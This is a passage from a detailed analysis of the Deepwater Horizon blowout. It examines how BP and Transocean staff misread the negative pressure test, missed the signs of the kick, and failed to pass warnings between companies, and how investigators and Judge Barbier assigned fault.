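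What was said in the cabin is uncertain. Anderson and Revette were dead, and both well site leaders were unwilling to speak to the commission's lawyers. The lawyers had to rely on BP's notes of its own interviews with the two leaders and on testimony from Lee Lambert, a BP trainee who was present. Transocean disputes these accounts. The lawyers found them consistent with one another and had no evidence that contradicted them. This is limited support, because all three men worked for BP, which had an obvious interest in blaming Transocean's crew.

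The judge was more sceptical and thought that the theory had probably started with Kaluza, whose explanation was more detailed than the one Lambert attributed to Anderson and did not mention Anderson as the source. Lambert's account is not simply a defence of BP, though. He testified that he had asked Kaluza whether the effect was possible and that Kaluza had said yes. He also admitted that, on reflection, the explanation made no sense. It is unclear from the evidence who thought of it first, but by either account the BP and Transocean men both accepted it.

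### What the men on the rig had to go on

The people running the test had no written criteria for passing it. *Appendix G* lists six BP documents covering the test, the last sent at 3:36 p.m. on April 20, after preparations had begun. The commission's lawyers found that none of BP's versions explained what pressures or volumes to expect, what counted as a pass, or what to do if the well failed. Kaluza told BP's investigators, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails." The most detailed instructions came from Leo Lindner, M-I SWACO's drilling fluids engineer, who was mainly working out how much fluid to pump. His procedure included a step to conduct the test but no instructions for doing so.

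The industry had no standard procedure for the test, and the regulator did not require it. Transocean did not train its crews to run or interpret it and expected them to learn on the job. Kaluza and Morel both asked Lindner that day how the crew usually ran the test. Hafle, who had telephoned Kaluza in the afternoon about the changed plan, thought afterward that Kaluza "wasn't really clear" on the procedure, but neither man did anything about it.

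BP's staff also had an incomplete understanding of what counted as a pass. Kaluza, Vidrine and Morel all described the test to investigators in terms of "flow or no-flow", leaving out pressure. By that standard, 30 minutes without flow from the kill line was a pass, and the 1,400 psi only needed an explanation. This is probably a better explanation than carelessness for why the test was accepted. The judge found that the crew had taken the test seriously, and he gave little weight to Vidrine's claim that the men had joked about his concern over the pressure.

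Transocean has argued that its men were tradesmen who could not be expected to interpret such complicated results. The commission's lawyers pointed out that a negative pressure test amounts to underbalancing a well on purpose and watching for a kick. Transocean expected its crews to recognise kicks during drilling, when more is happening to confuse them.

The shift change made it harder to see the pattern. Kaluza left for his office after the 3 p.m. safety meeting and came back when Wheeler was refilling the riser, so he missed the 2,325 psi reading and probably the first failed bleed. Vidrine arrived even later, so neither of the men responsible for the final decision had watched the whole test. Kaluza's latest performance review had criticised him for spending too little time on the rig floor, although it is unclear which occasions it referred to.

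A sheet of expected pressures and volumes would have exposed the first bad reading at 4:53. If the well site leaders had known about M-I SWACO's caveat, they might have distrusted the kill line. They might also have been more suspicious if the warnings about the cement and the Sedco 711 had reached the rig.

Even so, the failure was mostly a misreading of data that everyone could see. The men knew that the drill pipe showed 1,400 psi and that this was odd, and they talked about it for over an hour. To conclude that the well had failed the test, they needed only the rule that pressure on either pipe means failure, not a laboratory report or a risk analysis. The experts at the trial regarded that rule as basic knowledge for anyone in drilling. BP's well site leaders had less excuse than most for not applying it, since industry practice gave them the final decision on the test.

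### Who else could have corrected the reading

During the test, shortly before the shift change, BP and Transocean executives touring the rig came into the already crowded driller's cabin. Daun Winslow, one of the Transocean executives, saw that the drilling team was confused about something. When the tour moved on, he asked Harrell and Ezell to stay and help, and Harrell then had the ring tightened.

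Winslow was right to intervene, and he solved the problem the men knew about. But the visitors had left before the pressure reached 1,400 psi. Ezell said he had also left by then, although some witnesses said he was there for the later discussion. Harrell seems to have heard about the leak but not about the strange pressures, and he thought the test had succeeded. O'Bryan, who later sent the question marks, was still aboard that night. The commission's lawyers found no sign that anyone in the cabin asked him or any other manager about the reading.

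No one asked Houston for advice during the test, as far as the commission's lawyers could establish. One Transocean employee testified that Kaluza telephoned Guide after the first test, but Guide denied it. The telephone records do not settle whether that call took place, but they show that Guide made several short calls to the rig during the test. He said he was checking on the executives' visit and that the test did not come up.

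The commission's lawyers found that neither company had a specific rule requiring staff to report the result of a negative pressure test to shore. Both expected their people to call if they were unsure. Morel told BP's investigators that a decision tree included an instruction to contact Guide if the test was unsuccessful. He also said that his April 20 instructions required the rig to send Houston the results of a later test on the upper cement plug, but included no similar requirement for the negative test.

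Transocean's well control handbook came closer to such a rule. According to the *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report*, the handbook required the crew to consult a "manager", who had to be satisfied that the barriers had been suitably tested. It did not clearly define this manager, and BP could not find out whether the crew had consulted anyone.

BP's arrangement depended on the men recognising that they had a problem. When they recognised one, they were willing to call shore, as BP staff on the rig had done the day before about the trouble with the float valves. Guide later said he would have expected a call about pressures like these, but the men had decided that the well had passed the test.

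### The call between Vidrine and Hafle

About an hour after the test ended, Vidrine spoke about it by telephone with Hafle, an engineer on shore. The call lasted from 8:52 to 9:02 p.m., while the crew was replacing the mud in the riser with seawater. The commission's lawyers wrote that Hafle had called to see how the work was going. But according to BP's notes of a July 2010 interview with Hafle, which the judge relied on, Vidrine called him to ask how to test the upper cement plug.

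According to those notes, Vidrine mentioned that the kill line had shown zero pressure while there was still pressure on the drill pipe. Hafle replied that this could not happen in a test with the valves set correctly, and suggested trapped pressure or a wrongly set valve as possible causes. Vidrine said he was fully satisfied. He had watched the kill line for 30 minutes and not seen a drip. Hafle assumed the matter was settled.

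Other accounts suggest that Vidrine never specifically mentioned the drill pipe pressure, and the commission's lawyers said only that he might have. Hafle told BP he was unsure whether Vidrine meant the first test or the second. Neither man testified at the trial. However, Hafle had the rig's live data on his screen and could have looked up the pressures himself.

The judge accepted the version in the notes and strongly criticized Hafle, who could simply have asked which test Vidrine meant if he lacked context. Hafle also had reasons to be suspicious, since he had thought the design of the cement job was "on [the] ragged edge" and knew about the trouble with the float valves. The judge also blamed Vidrine, who had seen both readings himself and needed no further context. By BP's own modelling, the well began to flow at about 8:52, as the call started, and oil and gas did not get past the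 blowout preventer until about 9:38. To repeat the test, the crew would first have stopped the pumps and closed the annular preventer, and the judge found that these steps alone would have prevented the blowout.

BP's published report did not mention the call and said the investigators had found "no evidence" that the rig crew or the well site leaders had consulted anyone outside their team about the pressure. The judge called this "patently false" because BP's investigators had the interview notes, and he inferred that they had left the call out to spare BP further blame. Mark Bly, who led the investigation, testified that he had omitted it because it came after the men had accepted the test. That is a poor reason to omit it from an investigation into why nobody caught the mistake in time, though it would be a fair one if the report only had to explain how the men misread the test.

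If the notes are accurate, Hafle saw within a few minutes that the two readings contradicted each other, which the men on the rig had failed to accept in more than an hour of discussion. This supports requiring a call to shore before the crew removes any more mud. But such a rule could still fail. Hafle raised the right objection and then let Vidrine reassure him, and there is no evidence that Vidrine told Transocean's crew what Hafle had said. To be of much use, the rule would have to make the crew wait until the engineer on shore had looked at the readings and agreed that the well had passed.

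## Well data in the last two hours before the blowout

At about 8 p.m., after Vidrine had declared the negative pressure test a success, the crew reopened the annular preventer. This put the weight of the mud in the riser back on the well and temporarily stopped the flow. The crew then began pumping seawater down the drill pipe to push the remaining mud and spacer out through the riser. As the column got lighter, the well became underbalanced again and began to flow at about 8:52, or 8:50 by Transocean's estimate. Closing the well before about 9:38, when oil and gas passed the blowout preventer, would probably have prevented the disaster. The rig's instruments had recorded signs of the flow by then, but nobody recognised it as a kick until about 9:40, when mud spilled onto the rig floor.

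### How a crew detects a kick

As on the Sedco 711, the most reliable check is to compare the fluid going in with the fluid coming out. If the pumps draw from the rig's fluid tanks, called pits, and the returns go back to the same pits, the total stays constant in a sealed well, and a rise means that the rock is adding fluid. If the fluid going in comes from somewhere else, somebody has to do a calculation:

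gain = increase in pit volume − (pump strokes × volume per stroke)

If the pumps have sent down 500 barrels and the pits have gained 540, the other 40 came from the rock.

Crews also compare the flow into the well, calculated from pump speed, with the flow out, measured by a meter on the return line. The simplest way to do this is a flow check, in which the crew stops the pumps and looks at the return line. Some fluid keeps draining for a short time, in a pattern that differs from rig to rig, and then the flow should stop.

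Drill pipe pressure is harder to interpret. It should fall steadily while seawater replaces heavier fluid around the pipe, and stay constant when the pumps are off. But a clogged pipe or a worn pump can also change it, and a kick can raise or lower it. A fourth sign is extra gas in the returning fluid.

The two flow meters on the Deepwater Horizon were crude. Transocean's used a paddle that the passing fluid lifted, and Sperry's used sound to measure the depth of fluid in the line. Hopkins thought both were better at showing a change in flow than at measuring the flow itself. Their positions mattered more that night because the return line forked, with one branch going to the pits and the other into the sea. Transocean's meter was upstream of the fork. Sperry's meter and the rig's flow camera were on the branch to the pits, so they could not detect fluid going overboard.

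### How other work hid the signals

The crew started pumping seawater at 8:02. They drew it directly from the ocean, bypassing the pits, so anyone comparing volumes had to do the calculation by hand. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found no evidence that anyone did. The crew could have kept the comparison simple by running the seawater through the pits first. Cranes were also moving on deck from about 8:20, and the sway probably made the flow readings erratic.

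At 8:28 the crew began emptying a trip tank, a small tank used to top up the well. Its contents ran past the flow meters and into the same pits as the fluid returning from the well. According to Hopkins, an alarm warned of excess flow. Joseph Keith, the Sperry mudlogger, called the drillers, who told him about the tank.

Six minutes later, the crew switched the returns to a reserve pit, emptied the rig's sand traps into the pits it had been using, and started refilling the trip tank. Nobody told Keith about the switch. He noticed a slow gain in the original pits and called Lindner, the M-I SWACO engineer, who explained that the extra fluid came from the sand traps. At 8:49 the crew moved the returns to another pit.

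Keith paid attention and asked sensible questions, and the answers he got seem to have been true. But they also led him to expect harmless explanations. Hopkins found that Keith came to attribute all the odd readings to the drillers' work. Keith later said that he was unhappy about the simultaneous activities but saw no imminent danger, so he did not consider using his right to stop the job. The commission's lawyers found that he told no one about his concerns.

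Earlier that day, as the crew prepared to pump mud to a supply boat, another mudlogger, Cathleenia Willis, had complained to assistant driller Donald Clark that the transfer would make it harder to monitor the pits. The *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* cites a mudlogger's account that the crew had promised to tell the mudloggers when the transfer was over. It finished at 5:17 p.m., but nobody told them. BP's investigators found no evidence that either the crew or the mudloggers monitored the pits between 1:28 p.m., when the transfer began, and 9:10 p.m.

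At 8:59, with the well already flowing, the crew slowed the pumps and emptied the trip tanks again. The flow out should have fallen, but it rose. Some of the extra fluid came from the tanks and some from the reservoir, and the meter measured only the combined flow. Keith had just left for a 10-to-15-minute break after telling the drillers.

The biggest loss of information came at 9:10. Spacer had reached the rig, and the crew had stopped the pumps for a sheen test, which checks whether a fluid would leave an oily film on the sea. Before the result came back, the crew opened the overboard line to dump the spacer, and the returns then bypassed the pits, the gas sensors, Sperry's flow meter and the camera. This was half an hour before the crew recognised the kick, although Oil & Gas Journal's *Report cites decisions, multiple causes for Macondo well blowout, oil spill* (2011) gave the impression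 that the crew bypassed a critical meter after discovering a flow of oil and gas.

BP made this worse by using leftover material as spacer, because there was then about twice the usual amount to dump. Hopkins noted that BP's onshore environmental staff had approved the disposal, but that nobody had considered how it would affect the mudlogger. The disposal left Keith "effectively blind" to the flow.

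Much of this work could have waited. Tank cleaners were due at midnight, and the crew was moving mud to get ready for them. The judge in the civil trial held BP largely responsible for allowing so much work at once, because its well site leaders decided whether other jobs could go on during the displacement.

### What the pressure readings showed

The drillers and the mudlogger had access to drill pipe pressure readings throughout. The figures below, including the estimates of how much oil and gas had entered the well, come from the *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report*.

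| Time (p.m.) | Pumps | Drill pipe pressure | In a sealed well | Estimated inflow so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9:01 to 9:08 | Steady | Rose from 1,250 to 1,350 psi | Slow fall | 39 barrels |
| 9:08 to 9:14 | Off | Rose from 1,017 to 1,263 psi | No change | Rising by about 9 barrels a minute |
| 9:31 to 9:34 | Off | Rose from 1,240 to 1,750 psi | No change | 300 barrels at 9:31 |
| 9:36 to 9:38 | Off | Fell to about 750 psi when the crew bled it, then rose to 1,400 | A fall, then no change | Not given |
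| 9:39 to 9:42 | Off | Fell from 1,400 to 338 psi | No change | 1,000 barrels at 9:41 |

The first rise in drill pipe pressure was easy to miss because it was only 100 psi over seven minutes, and the International Association of Drilling Contractors lists a fall, rather than a rise, as a sign of a kick. The judge thought that a competent person might not have recognised it. The commission's lawyers accepted that it would have looked subtle on the trend lines, but thought the numbers on the screen would have made it clearer. The pressure had also been falling for at least 40 minutes before it rose. The rise alone did not prove that the well was flowing, but it was a good reason to stop and check. Keith looked back over the log after his break and saw nothing wrong. By 9:08 the well had taken in about as much fluid as in the entire March 8 kick.

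The second rise was much stronger evidence. With the pumps off, nothing on the rig should have been pushing fluid through the well. BP's investigators concluded that oil and gas entering at the bottom were driving mud up around the drill pipe. This made the column outside the pipe heavier, so it pushed harder on the seawater inside, through the U-tube effect described earlier. If the mud only replaced seawater, the rise of 246 psi corresponds to about 850 feet of mud. An observer could not have worked out the size of the kick from this reading alone, but could have seen that fluid was moving while the pumps were off.

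After the pumps stopped at 9:08, Sperry's flow meter also showed fluid coming out for longer than was normal on this rig, until the crew opened the overboard line and bypassed the meter. But Keith looked at the camera picture and saw no flow. The commission's lawyers suggested that he might have mistaken the flow for ordinary draining, looked too briefly, or looked after the crew had already sent the fluid overboard. The flow might also have been too slight to see. A flow check normally deserves more trust than a pressure trend, so his mistake is understandable. Nobody seems to have double-checked by going to look at the line upstream of the fork. The judge found that the drillers and Keith should have noticed the anomalies and investigated before pumping resumed at 9:14.

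At 9:17 pressure spiked as the crew started another pump, and a relief valve blew. The crew shut down three pumps at once and sent men to investigate. They reacted quickly to this sudden change, but the repair distracted them from watching for a gradual one. At about 9:20, Ezell, the senior toolpusher, called the rig floor to ask how the displacement was going, and Anderson told him, "It's going fine."

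By 9:27 the kill line showed about 800 psi while the drill pipe showed about 2,500. Revette and Anderson noticed the difference and stopped the pumps. For the next ten minutes they discussed it and had a man bleed the drill pipe, but they did not check for flow or close the well. A witness described them as concerned but calm. They did not ask Keith, Vidrine or their own superiors for help.

Hopkins considered this reasonable, because pressure anomalies have many causes and a crew has to investigate before acting. That is a fair defence of the men's response to the first rise, but a much weaker one by 9:31, when the pumps were off and the pressure was climbing quickly. All the drilling experts at the trial agreed that the crew should have checked for flow and immediately shut the well. Transocean's own expert summed up the standard as "Shut in and then figure out what you've got". Revette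 did not need BP's permission to shut the well, and he had seven minutes before oil and gas passed the preventer.

Transocean's investigators were more forgiving. They said several signs of the kick could be identified "with the benefit of hindsight", Marine Link reported. This fits the first sign, but it doesn't explain well why the crew missed the later ones, since they had noticed the strange pressures and stopped work because of them.

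At about 9:41 the crew closed the annular preventer, but it did not seal completely. The crew also sent the fluid coming up the riser to the mud-gas separator instead of overboard. The separator was designed for small amounts of gas, and the flow soon overwhelmed it, spreading gas across the rig. The preventer had probably sealed around the drill pipe by 9:47, but gas already in the riser kept coming up, and the gas exploded at 9:49.

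### Who was watching on the rig

Revette, as driller, had primary responsibility for monitoring the well. He had screens showing both data systems, a video feed, and a window onto the rig floor. He was also running the displacement and dealing with the broken pump. An assistant driller beside him could see the same screens. After 9:10 they still had Transocean's flow meter, which should have shown that the well was flowing. The meter's data was lost when the rig sank, so nobody knows whether the meter failed or the men overlooked its readings.

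Keith sat one flight of stairs away with 12 screens. His job was to provide a second check on the well data, but he could only interpret the data if the drillers told him when they moved fluid. Accounts differ on whether he could see Transocean's flow meter. The commission's lawyers wrote that his screens showed data from both systems, while the judge found that Transocean's data was not available to mudloggers. If the judge was right, Keith had no measurement of flow out after 9:10, though he could still see the drill pipe pressure.

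Vidrine was on the rig floor for the sheen test, then ordered pumping to resume and went back to his office to do paperwork. Screens in his office constantly displayed both data systems and the video. Nobody expected a well site leader to watch them every minute, but the commission's lawyers thought he should have personally monitored such a risky displacement.

The displays also depended on the people using them. The driller had to set alarms by hand and could switch them off. Crews typically set none for flow, because the pumps stop and start too often. No software calculated the difference between the volume of seawater pumped in and the volume of mud coming out, and nobody had prepared a schedule of the pressures to expect at each stage.

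The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill wanted automated alarms and calculations. Hopkins doubted that these would work without very different technology, since software without data on a tank transfer could flag it as a kick. The 8:28 alarm supports his view, because it detected a real increase in flow that had a harmless cause. But software could have done the simple subtraction, and a sensor on the overboard valve could have shown Keith where the fluid was going.

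### Live data that nobody had to watch

BP had a room in Houston for the Deepwater Horizon where screens showed the live Sperry-Sun data. Its engineers could also open the data on their own computers, and Hafle had it in front of him during his call with Vidrine. But BP had no policy requiring anyone on shore to watch it, even part-time. According to the commission's lawyers, BP typically used such rooms only for meetings. BP and its partners in the well used the data to study geology, and Sperry's staff on shore used it for customer support and quality control.

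BP's explanation was that people on shore would struggle to understand the data without knowing what was happening on the rig. This is partly true. At 8:59 an engineer in Houston would have seen the flow out rise without knowing that the crew was emptying the trip tanks. Hopkins noted that an analyst who later interpreted the data for federal investigators first needed a long briefing from Keith, and concluded that live data is of little help on shore unless people there often speak by phone with the rig.

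The commission's lawyers replied that BP could have overcome this difficulty, and that a second person monitoring the well from shore would clearly have helped, for instance during the negative pressure test. They also pointed out that BP was already planning a system, the Efficient Reservoir Access Advisor, to give rigs real-time support from specialists on shore. It was not due to be fully running until November 2013, but BP could have assigned somebody on shore to watch the existing screens in the meantime. BP had said in an internal presentation on April 14, 2010 that the warning signs of earlier drilling problems were usually present but "invisible in the mountain of data".

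The lawyers had the better argument, because missing context was a reason to telephone the rig, and some of the most important readings could be understood with very little context. During the sheen test, the data sent to Houston showed that the pumps were off and the drill pipe pressure was rising. An engineer who noticed this by 9:14 would have had 24 minutes to call the rig before oil and gas reached the riser. The call might still not have helped, since the crew could have offered another harmless explanation, as it had to Keith.

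Anyone on shore assigned to watch the data would therefore also have needed regular updates from the rig and the authority to have the pumps stopped. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, found that apparently no one in authority on shore had to review critical data and give the rig an opinion before work could continue. BP's planned system would have brought in more expertise, but it focused on drilling, which the Deepwater Horizon's crew had finished before April 20.

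## What the investigations and the court concluded, 2010 to 2016

Investigators spent six years on the Macondo blowout and largely agreed on what had happened. The cement did not seal the well, BP and Transocean staff misread the test that showed this, and the crew closed the well too late. The accounts differ more on who should have given what information to whom, and BP, Transocean and Halliburton each tended to place that duty on one of the others.

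### Where each account placed the duty

BP published its investigation in September 2010, and Transocean followed in June 2011. One of the public inquiries, by a federal Joint Investigation Team from the Coast Guard and the offshore regulator, finished in 2011.

| Account | Who should have told or asked whom |
| --- | --- |
| BP's investigators and trial lawyers | Halliburton should have told BP about the failed cement tests, and Transocean's crew should have caught the kick |
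| Transocean's investigators | BP should have told the crew about the risks it had taken with the cement and the lack of adequate testing |
| Halliburton | BP, which made the decisions, should have asked for whatever it needed |
| National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill | BP should have gathered the facts and passed them on, and its contractors should have spoken up unprompted |
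| Joint Investigation Team | BP should have told Transocean about decisions that made the work riskier |
| National Academies | The companies should have learned from earlier near misses, with the operator answerable for the safety of the well |
| Chemical Safety Board | BP and Transocean should have settled beforehand who was responsible for what |

BP's investigators described a series of failures by several companies. This became known as the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every safeguard has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. The commission's lawyers rejected the idea that the failures had lined up by coincidence, and traced each of them to bad management. Their argument was better, because many of the failures were connected. For example, BP chose to use leftover material as spacer, which probably blocked the kill line during the pressure test. It also gave the crew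 more fluid to dump overboard later, where the mudlogger's instruments couldn't measure it.

Transocean complained, fairly, that BP had not explained the cement's risks to the crew. At the civil trial, Transocean's expert Calvin Barnhill said the crew "did not have a complete knowledge of all facts". But Transocean also argued, when resisting liability for the government's clean-up costs, that it had only operated the machinery while BP directed everything. The judge disagreed, because the crew could close the blowout preventer without asking BP. Missing information may explain why the crew trusted the cement too much, but not why they left the well open after seeing pressure build with the pumps off.

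Halliburton's lawyers argued at trial that cement jobs often fail and that crews can repair them. They said BP could have fixed any fault in the cement if it had not misread the negative pressure test. BP did misread the test, but this argument would excuse a contractor for not reporting almost any problem with cement, since the contractor could always count on a later test to find it. In *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), Hopkins found similar reasoning in other parts of the operation. People took less care over one safeguard because they were relying on the next, so the safeguards were less independent than they seemed.

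The commission's lawyers said BP had the main duty to share information but also called its contractors "unduly deferential". The Chemical Safety Board focused more on the vague division of safety roles between BP and Transocean, which it attributed partly to US regulations. These views are compatible, because if nobody has settled who must explain a cement job's risks to the crew, each company can honestly believe that another has done it.

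### How the judge divided the fault

Most of the federal lawsuits went to Judge Carl Barbier in New Orleans, in a combined proceeding called MDL 2179. The litigation involved about 3,000 cases and more than 100,000 named claimants. Barbier tried the question of what caused the blowout without a jury, between February and April 2013. He gave his decision in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014):

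| Company | Share of fault | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BP | 67% | Reckless |
| Transocean | 30% | Negligent |
| Halliburton | 3% | Negligent |

Barbier set these figures by weighing, as the law required, how many faults each company had committed, how serious they were and how much each had contributed to the disaster.

Several of Barbier's reasons concerned information. BP had the final say on the negative pressure test, and its well site leader, Vidrine, had heard Hafle's objection to the result, but Transocean's crew had not. BP had also moved the test to the kill line, although the crew normally used the drill pipe. Barbier agreed with one of BP's experts that the crew would have read the test correctly if BP had let them continue on the drill pipe. He thought that once BP had accepted the result, people on the rig probably assumed any trouble was safely behind cemented pipe. He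 therefore held BP partly responsible for the crew being slow to spot the kick.

He also considered that BP made its mistakes over a longer period and had time to think about its choices, while Transocean's crew had to react to an emergency that grew worse by the minute. This is a good reason to judge the crew less harshly, but it does little to excuse the state of the blowout preventer, since Transocean had gone more than two years without replacing a battery that its own policy required it to change every year.

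Barbier assigned Halliburton 3 percent of the fault because its mudlogger, who was monitoring the well, missed the warning signs during the sheen test. He called Halliburton's conduct over the cement "egregious" but assigned no fault for it, because he had found that the unstable cement did not cause the blowout. So the clearest case of one company withholding a safety result from another did not add to Halliburton's share of the fault. Negligence law assigns liability for causing harm, which makes the percentages a bad guide to how well each company shared what it knew.

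BP and Transocean had already pleaded guilty to crimes arising from the blowout. BP admitted that its well site leaders had "failed to alert engineers on the shore" to signs that the well was not secure. Transocean admitted that it and BP had not investigated the abnormal drill pipe pressure further.

Barbier thought the conduct of BP's employees deserved punitive damages, but he could not award them. The regional appeals court's rule required that the recklessness came from company policy, or that a policy-making official took part in it or approved it. Vidrine and Hafle did not make policy. Barbier was uncomfortable with this, and remarked that oil and gas under pressure presumably behave the same way whether an executive or a lower-ranking employee misreads the test.

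### The dispute over the broken casing

Barbier's decision not to blame Halliburton for the cement depended on his conclusion that most of it had escaped through a break in the casing. Before the cement job, the crew had tried nine times to convert the float valves near the bottom of the casing. On the ninth attempt, the pressure reached 3,142 psi and suddenly dropped. Mud then began to circulate, but at a lower pressure than expected. Barbier inferred that the casing had broken below the valves.

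Gene Beck, Halliburton's expert, gave the explanation. He acknowledged that about 3,000 psi would not normally break the pipe, which he thought could withstand at least 12,000. But he believed the crew had pushed the casing into debris at the bottom of the hole with a force of 140,000 pounds, compressing and buckling it, and that the sudden drop in pressure then sent a shock wave through the weakened pipe. Beck took the 140,000 figure from Sperry's sensor data. The daily drilling report recorded only 10,000 pounds, and he thought the people on the rig might not have noticed what had happened. If he was right, the rig's data contained evidence of the damage before anyone pumped cement.

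BP argued that the cement had gone to the right place and that nitrogen had then broken out of it, leaving gaps for oil and gas. Barbier found this less likely because the foamed cement outside the casing, the ordinary cement inside it and the float valves would each have had to fail and let the pressure through. He admitted that Beck's theory also involved an unlikely series of events, but thought the evidence for it was stronger. BP's modelling expert had run hundreds of simulations without testing a break in that part of the casing, so his work could not rule one out.

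BP asked Barbier to change this finding, blame Halliburton's cement and divide the fault again, or else hold a new trial. It said Beck's testimony about the weakened casing had taken it by surprise. Barbier refused in *Order As to BP's Motion to Amend the Phase One Findings* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014). He pointed out that BP's lawyer had prompted the testimony by asking Beck how the casing could have broken, and that other evidence supported the theory. Because he decided the motion mainly on procedural grounds, the order added little to the engineering case for a break.

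If BP's theory is right and unstable foam let the oil and gas through, Halliburton's silence was more serious, because the test results it kept from BP were warnings about a direct cause of the blowout. BP would still bear much of the blame for pumping the cement without a successful test.

### Secrecy after the blowout

Information also failed to pass between companies and investigators after the blowout, and money was a large part of the reason. The maximum pollution penalty was $1,100 a barrel, or $4,300 if a company had been grossly negligent. The court later found that 3.19 million barrels had reached the Gulf, so gross negligence raised the maximum penalty by more than $10 billion. An admission in a company's own investigation could help the government prove gross negligence.

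The contracts were useful for deciding in advance who would pay for an accident, but they also gave Transocean and Halliburton a financial reason not to reveal anything that looked worse than an ordinary mistake. BP had agreed to release both contractors from certain claims and to cover some of their liabilities. A finding of gross negligence would have cancelled the releases, and fraud might have cancelled the rest of the protection as well. Barbier upheld these terms because he found both contractors only negligent, so BP ultimately had to bear, for example, Transocean's liability for government clean-up costs.

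The Chemical Safety Board found that legal exposure had limited what BP and Transocean gave to investigators and the public. The board began its investigation late, in July 2010, after members of Congress requested it. BP cooperated, but Transocean denied that the board had jurisdiction and did not fully answer its subpoenas, and in 2013 a federal court ordered Transocean to comply. The board eventually collected almost a million documents from 24 companies and other parties. Some crew members had invoked their right against self-incrimination, and the board got their accounts only from testimony at a 2016 trial.

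Because of these delays, most of the earlier inquiries had to publish their conclusions before tests on the blowout preventer had finished or without all the results. Transocean's investigators were the exception, so for a time the fullest published analysis of the blowout preventer came from the company that had maintained it.

Halliburton gave the commission samples of cement ingredients and early interviews with Gagliano and another cement expert. After the commission's lawyers learned of the failed tests, they asked to interview Gagliano again, along with his supervisors and someone who could explain the laboratory's usual practices. They also asked for any document that set out how long to condition a sample or what counted as a pass. Halliburton produced no such documents and no witnesses. It said the interviews now seemed "more in the nature of adversarial depositions", designed to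 defend conclusions the lawyers had already reached.

A company facing lawsuits could reasonably worry about a second round of questions, but because Halliburton refused, Chevron had to guess at Halliburton's methods when testing the cement. Trade secrecy may have contributed, since cementing companies compete partly on their recipes and methods. However, Halliburton's stated reason concerned the fairness of the investigation, so the evidence for legal caution is much stronger.

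Halliburton also destroyed evidence, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destruction of Evidence* describes. In May 2010, Halliburton set up an internal group to examine the blowout, including whether BP's use of six centralizers instead of 21 had contributed. The company's cementing technology director had a program manager run two simulations in new software, Displace 3D. They showed little difference between six centralizers and 21, and the director told the manager to destroy the results. In June, the director asked a more experienced employee to repeat the comparison. The employee reached the same conclusion, and the director told him to "get rid of" those simulations too. Investigators could not recover the originals.

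The deleted results would have helped BP, because Halliburton was blaming BP for ignoring its advice on centralizers, and Halliburton's own software indicated that following the advice would have made little difference. Barbier also concluded, on other evidence, that using only six centralizers did not cause the cement to fail.

Halliburton pleaded guilty in 2013 to destroying evidence. The sentencing judge noted that the company had reported the deletions itself, cooperated with investigators and tried to recover the data. It received three years' probation and the maximum fine of $200,000, according to Fox Business' *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destroying Gulf Oil Spill Evidence*. It also voluntarily paid $55 million to a wildlife foundation. The fine alone was far too small to discourage anyone at a company of Halliburton's size from deleting awkward results.

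### Which warnings might have prevented the blowout

A missing warning affects the outcome only if the people who lacked it would have acted on it and their action would have worked. The missing warnings at Macondo differ a great deal in how well they meet these conditions. The assessments below are estimates, because several of the people who would have had to act are dead.

| Warning | Who lacked it | Would passing it on probably have prevented the blowout? |
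| --- | --- | --- |
| Three of the four foam test results | BP | Probably not, if the casing had broken; possibly, if BP's theory is right |
| The Sedco 711 advisories | The rig crew | Possibly, if the crew had worked out the expected pressures in advance |
| The combined risks of the cement job | The rig crew | Possibly, by making them more suspicious during the test |
| M-I SWACO's caveat that the spacer could clog | BP's well site leaders | Quite possibly, since they relied on the kill line reading |
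| Changes in the route of the returning fluid | The mudlogger | Uncertain, since he could still see the drill pipe pressure |
| Hafle's objection to the test result | The rig crew | Probably, if it had come with an order to stop the pumps |

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that Vidrine already knew about many of the risks, including the small number of centralizers and the lack of a successful foam test. If so, he had the final say and most of the relevant facts, and still accepted the negative pressure test, which weakens the case that a fuller briefing on the cement would have helped. But Transocean's crew knew less, and a briefing might have made them argue with him.

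It is also less certain than the commission's lawyers believed that a call to shore would have worked. Four of BP's onshore managers and engineers told the lawyers they would have insisted on more testing if the well site leaders had called about the "bladder effect". The lawyers thought these statements self-serving but believable. Hafle's conversation with Vidrine casts doubt on the statements, since Hafle recognised the contradiction and still let the matter drop. A different engineer might have been firmer, but the record gives no reason to assume so.

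Vidrine's failure to pass Hafle's objection to the crew is the strongest evidence for the silo explanation. When Revette and Anderson noticed the mismatched pressures at about 9:27, they apparently did not know that Hafle, an engineer in Houston, had questioned a similar mismatch during the test. The situations were not identical, because pumps had been running in the meantime and both pipes now showed pressure. But Hafle's objection would have given the two men a good reason to suspect the well itself while they still had about eleven minutes to close it.

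One warning reached the right people but did not prevent the problem. The blowout preventer had two control pods, either of which should have closed the shearing blades automatically when the explosion cut the preventer's links to the rig. One pod had a weak 27-volt battery, and the other had a valve with a coil wired backwards. On February 12, 2010, the manufacturer, Cameron, told Transocean that batteries in the rig's spare pod had run down in less than a year. Four days later, a Transocean manager sent the rig Cameron's advice on replacing batteries. A supervisor there tried to check the battery on February 19 but could not read its charge while the pod was attached to the well.

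Transocean had last changed that battery in November 2007. Raising the preventer to replace it would have been slow, expensive and risky. Transocean should have tested the battery before lowering the preventer to the seabed. Barbier found that a working pod would have sealed the well. The gas already above the preventer would still have exploded, but the rig would probably have survived and there would have been no oil spill. This warning passed from the manufacturer to the rig within a week, and someone acted on it, but it came too late because Transocean had neglected routine maintenance.

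### Other explanations

If better communication would have been decisive in only a few cases, other causes must have mattered too. Hopkins argued in *Disastrous Decisions* that the men running the pressure test expected it to confirm that the well was sealed, and that a small group looking for agreement easily accepted a bad theory. The commission's lawyers similarly thought that BP's well site leaders, who lacked clear criteria for a pass, had tried to reach a consensus with the crew.

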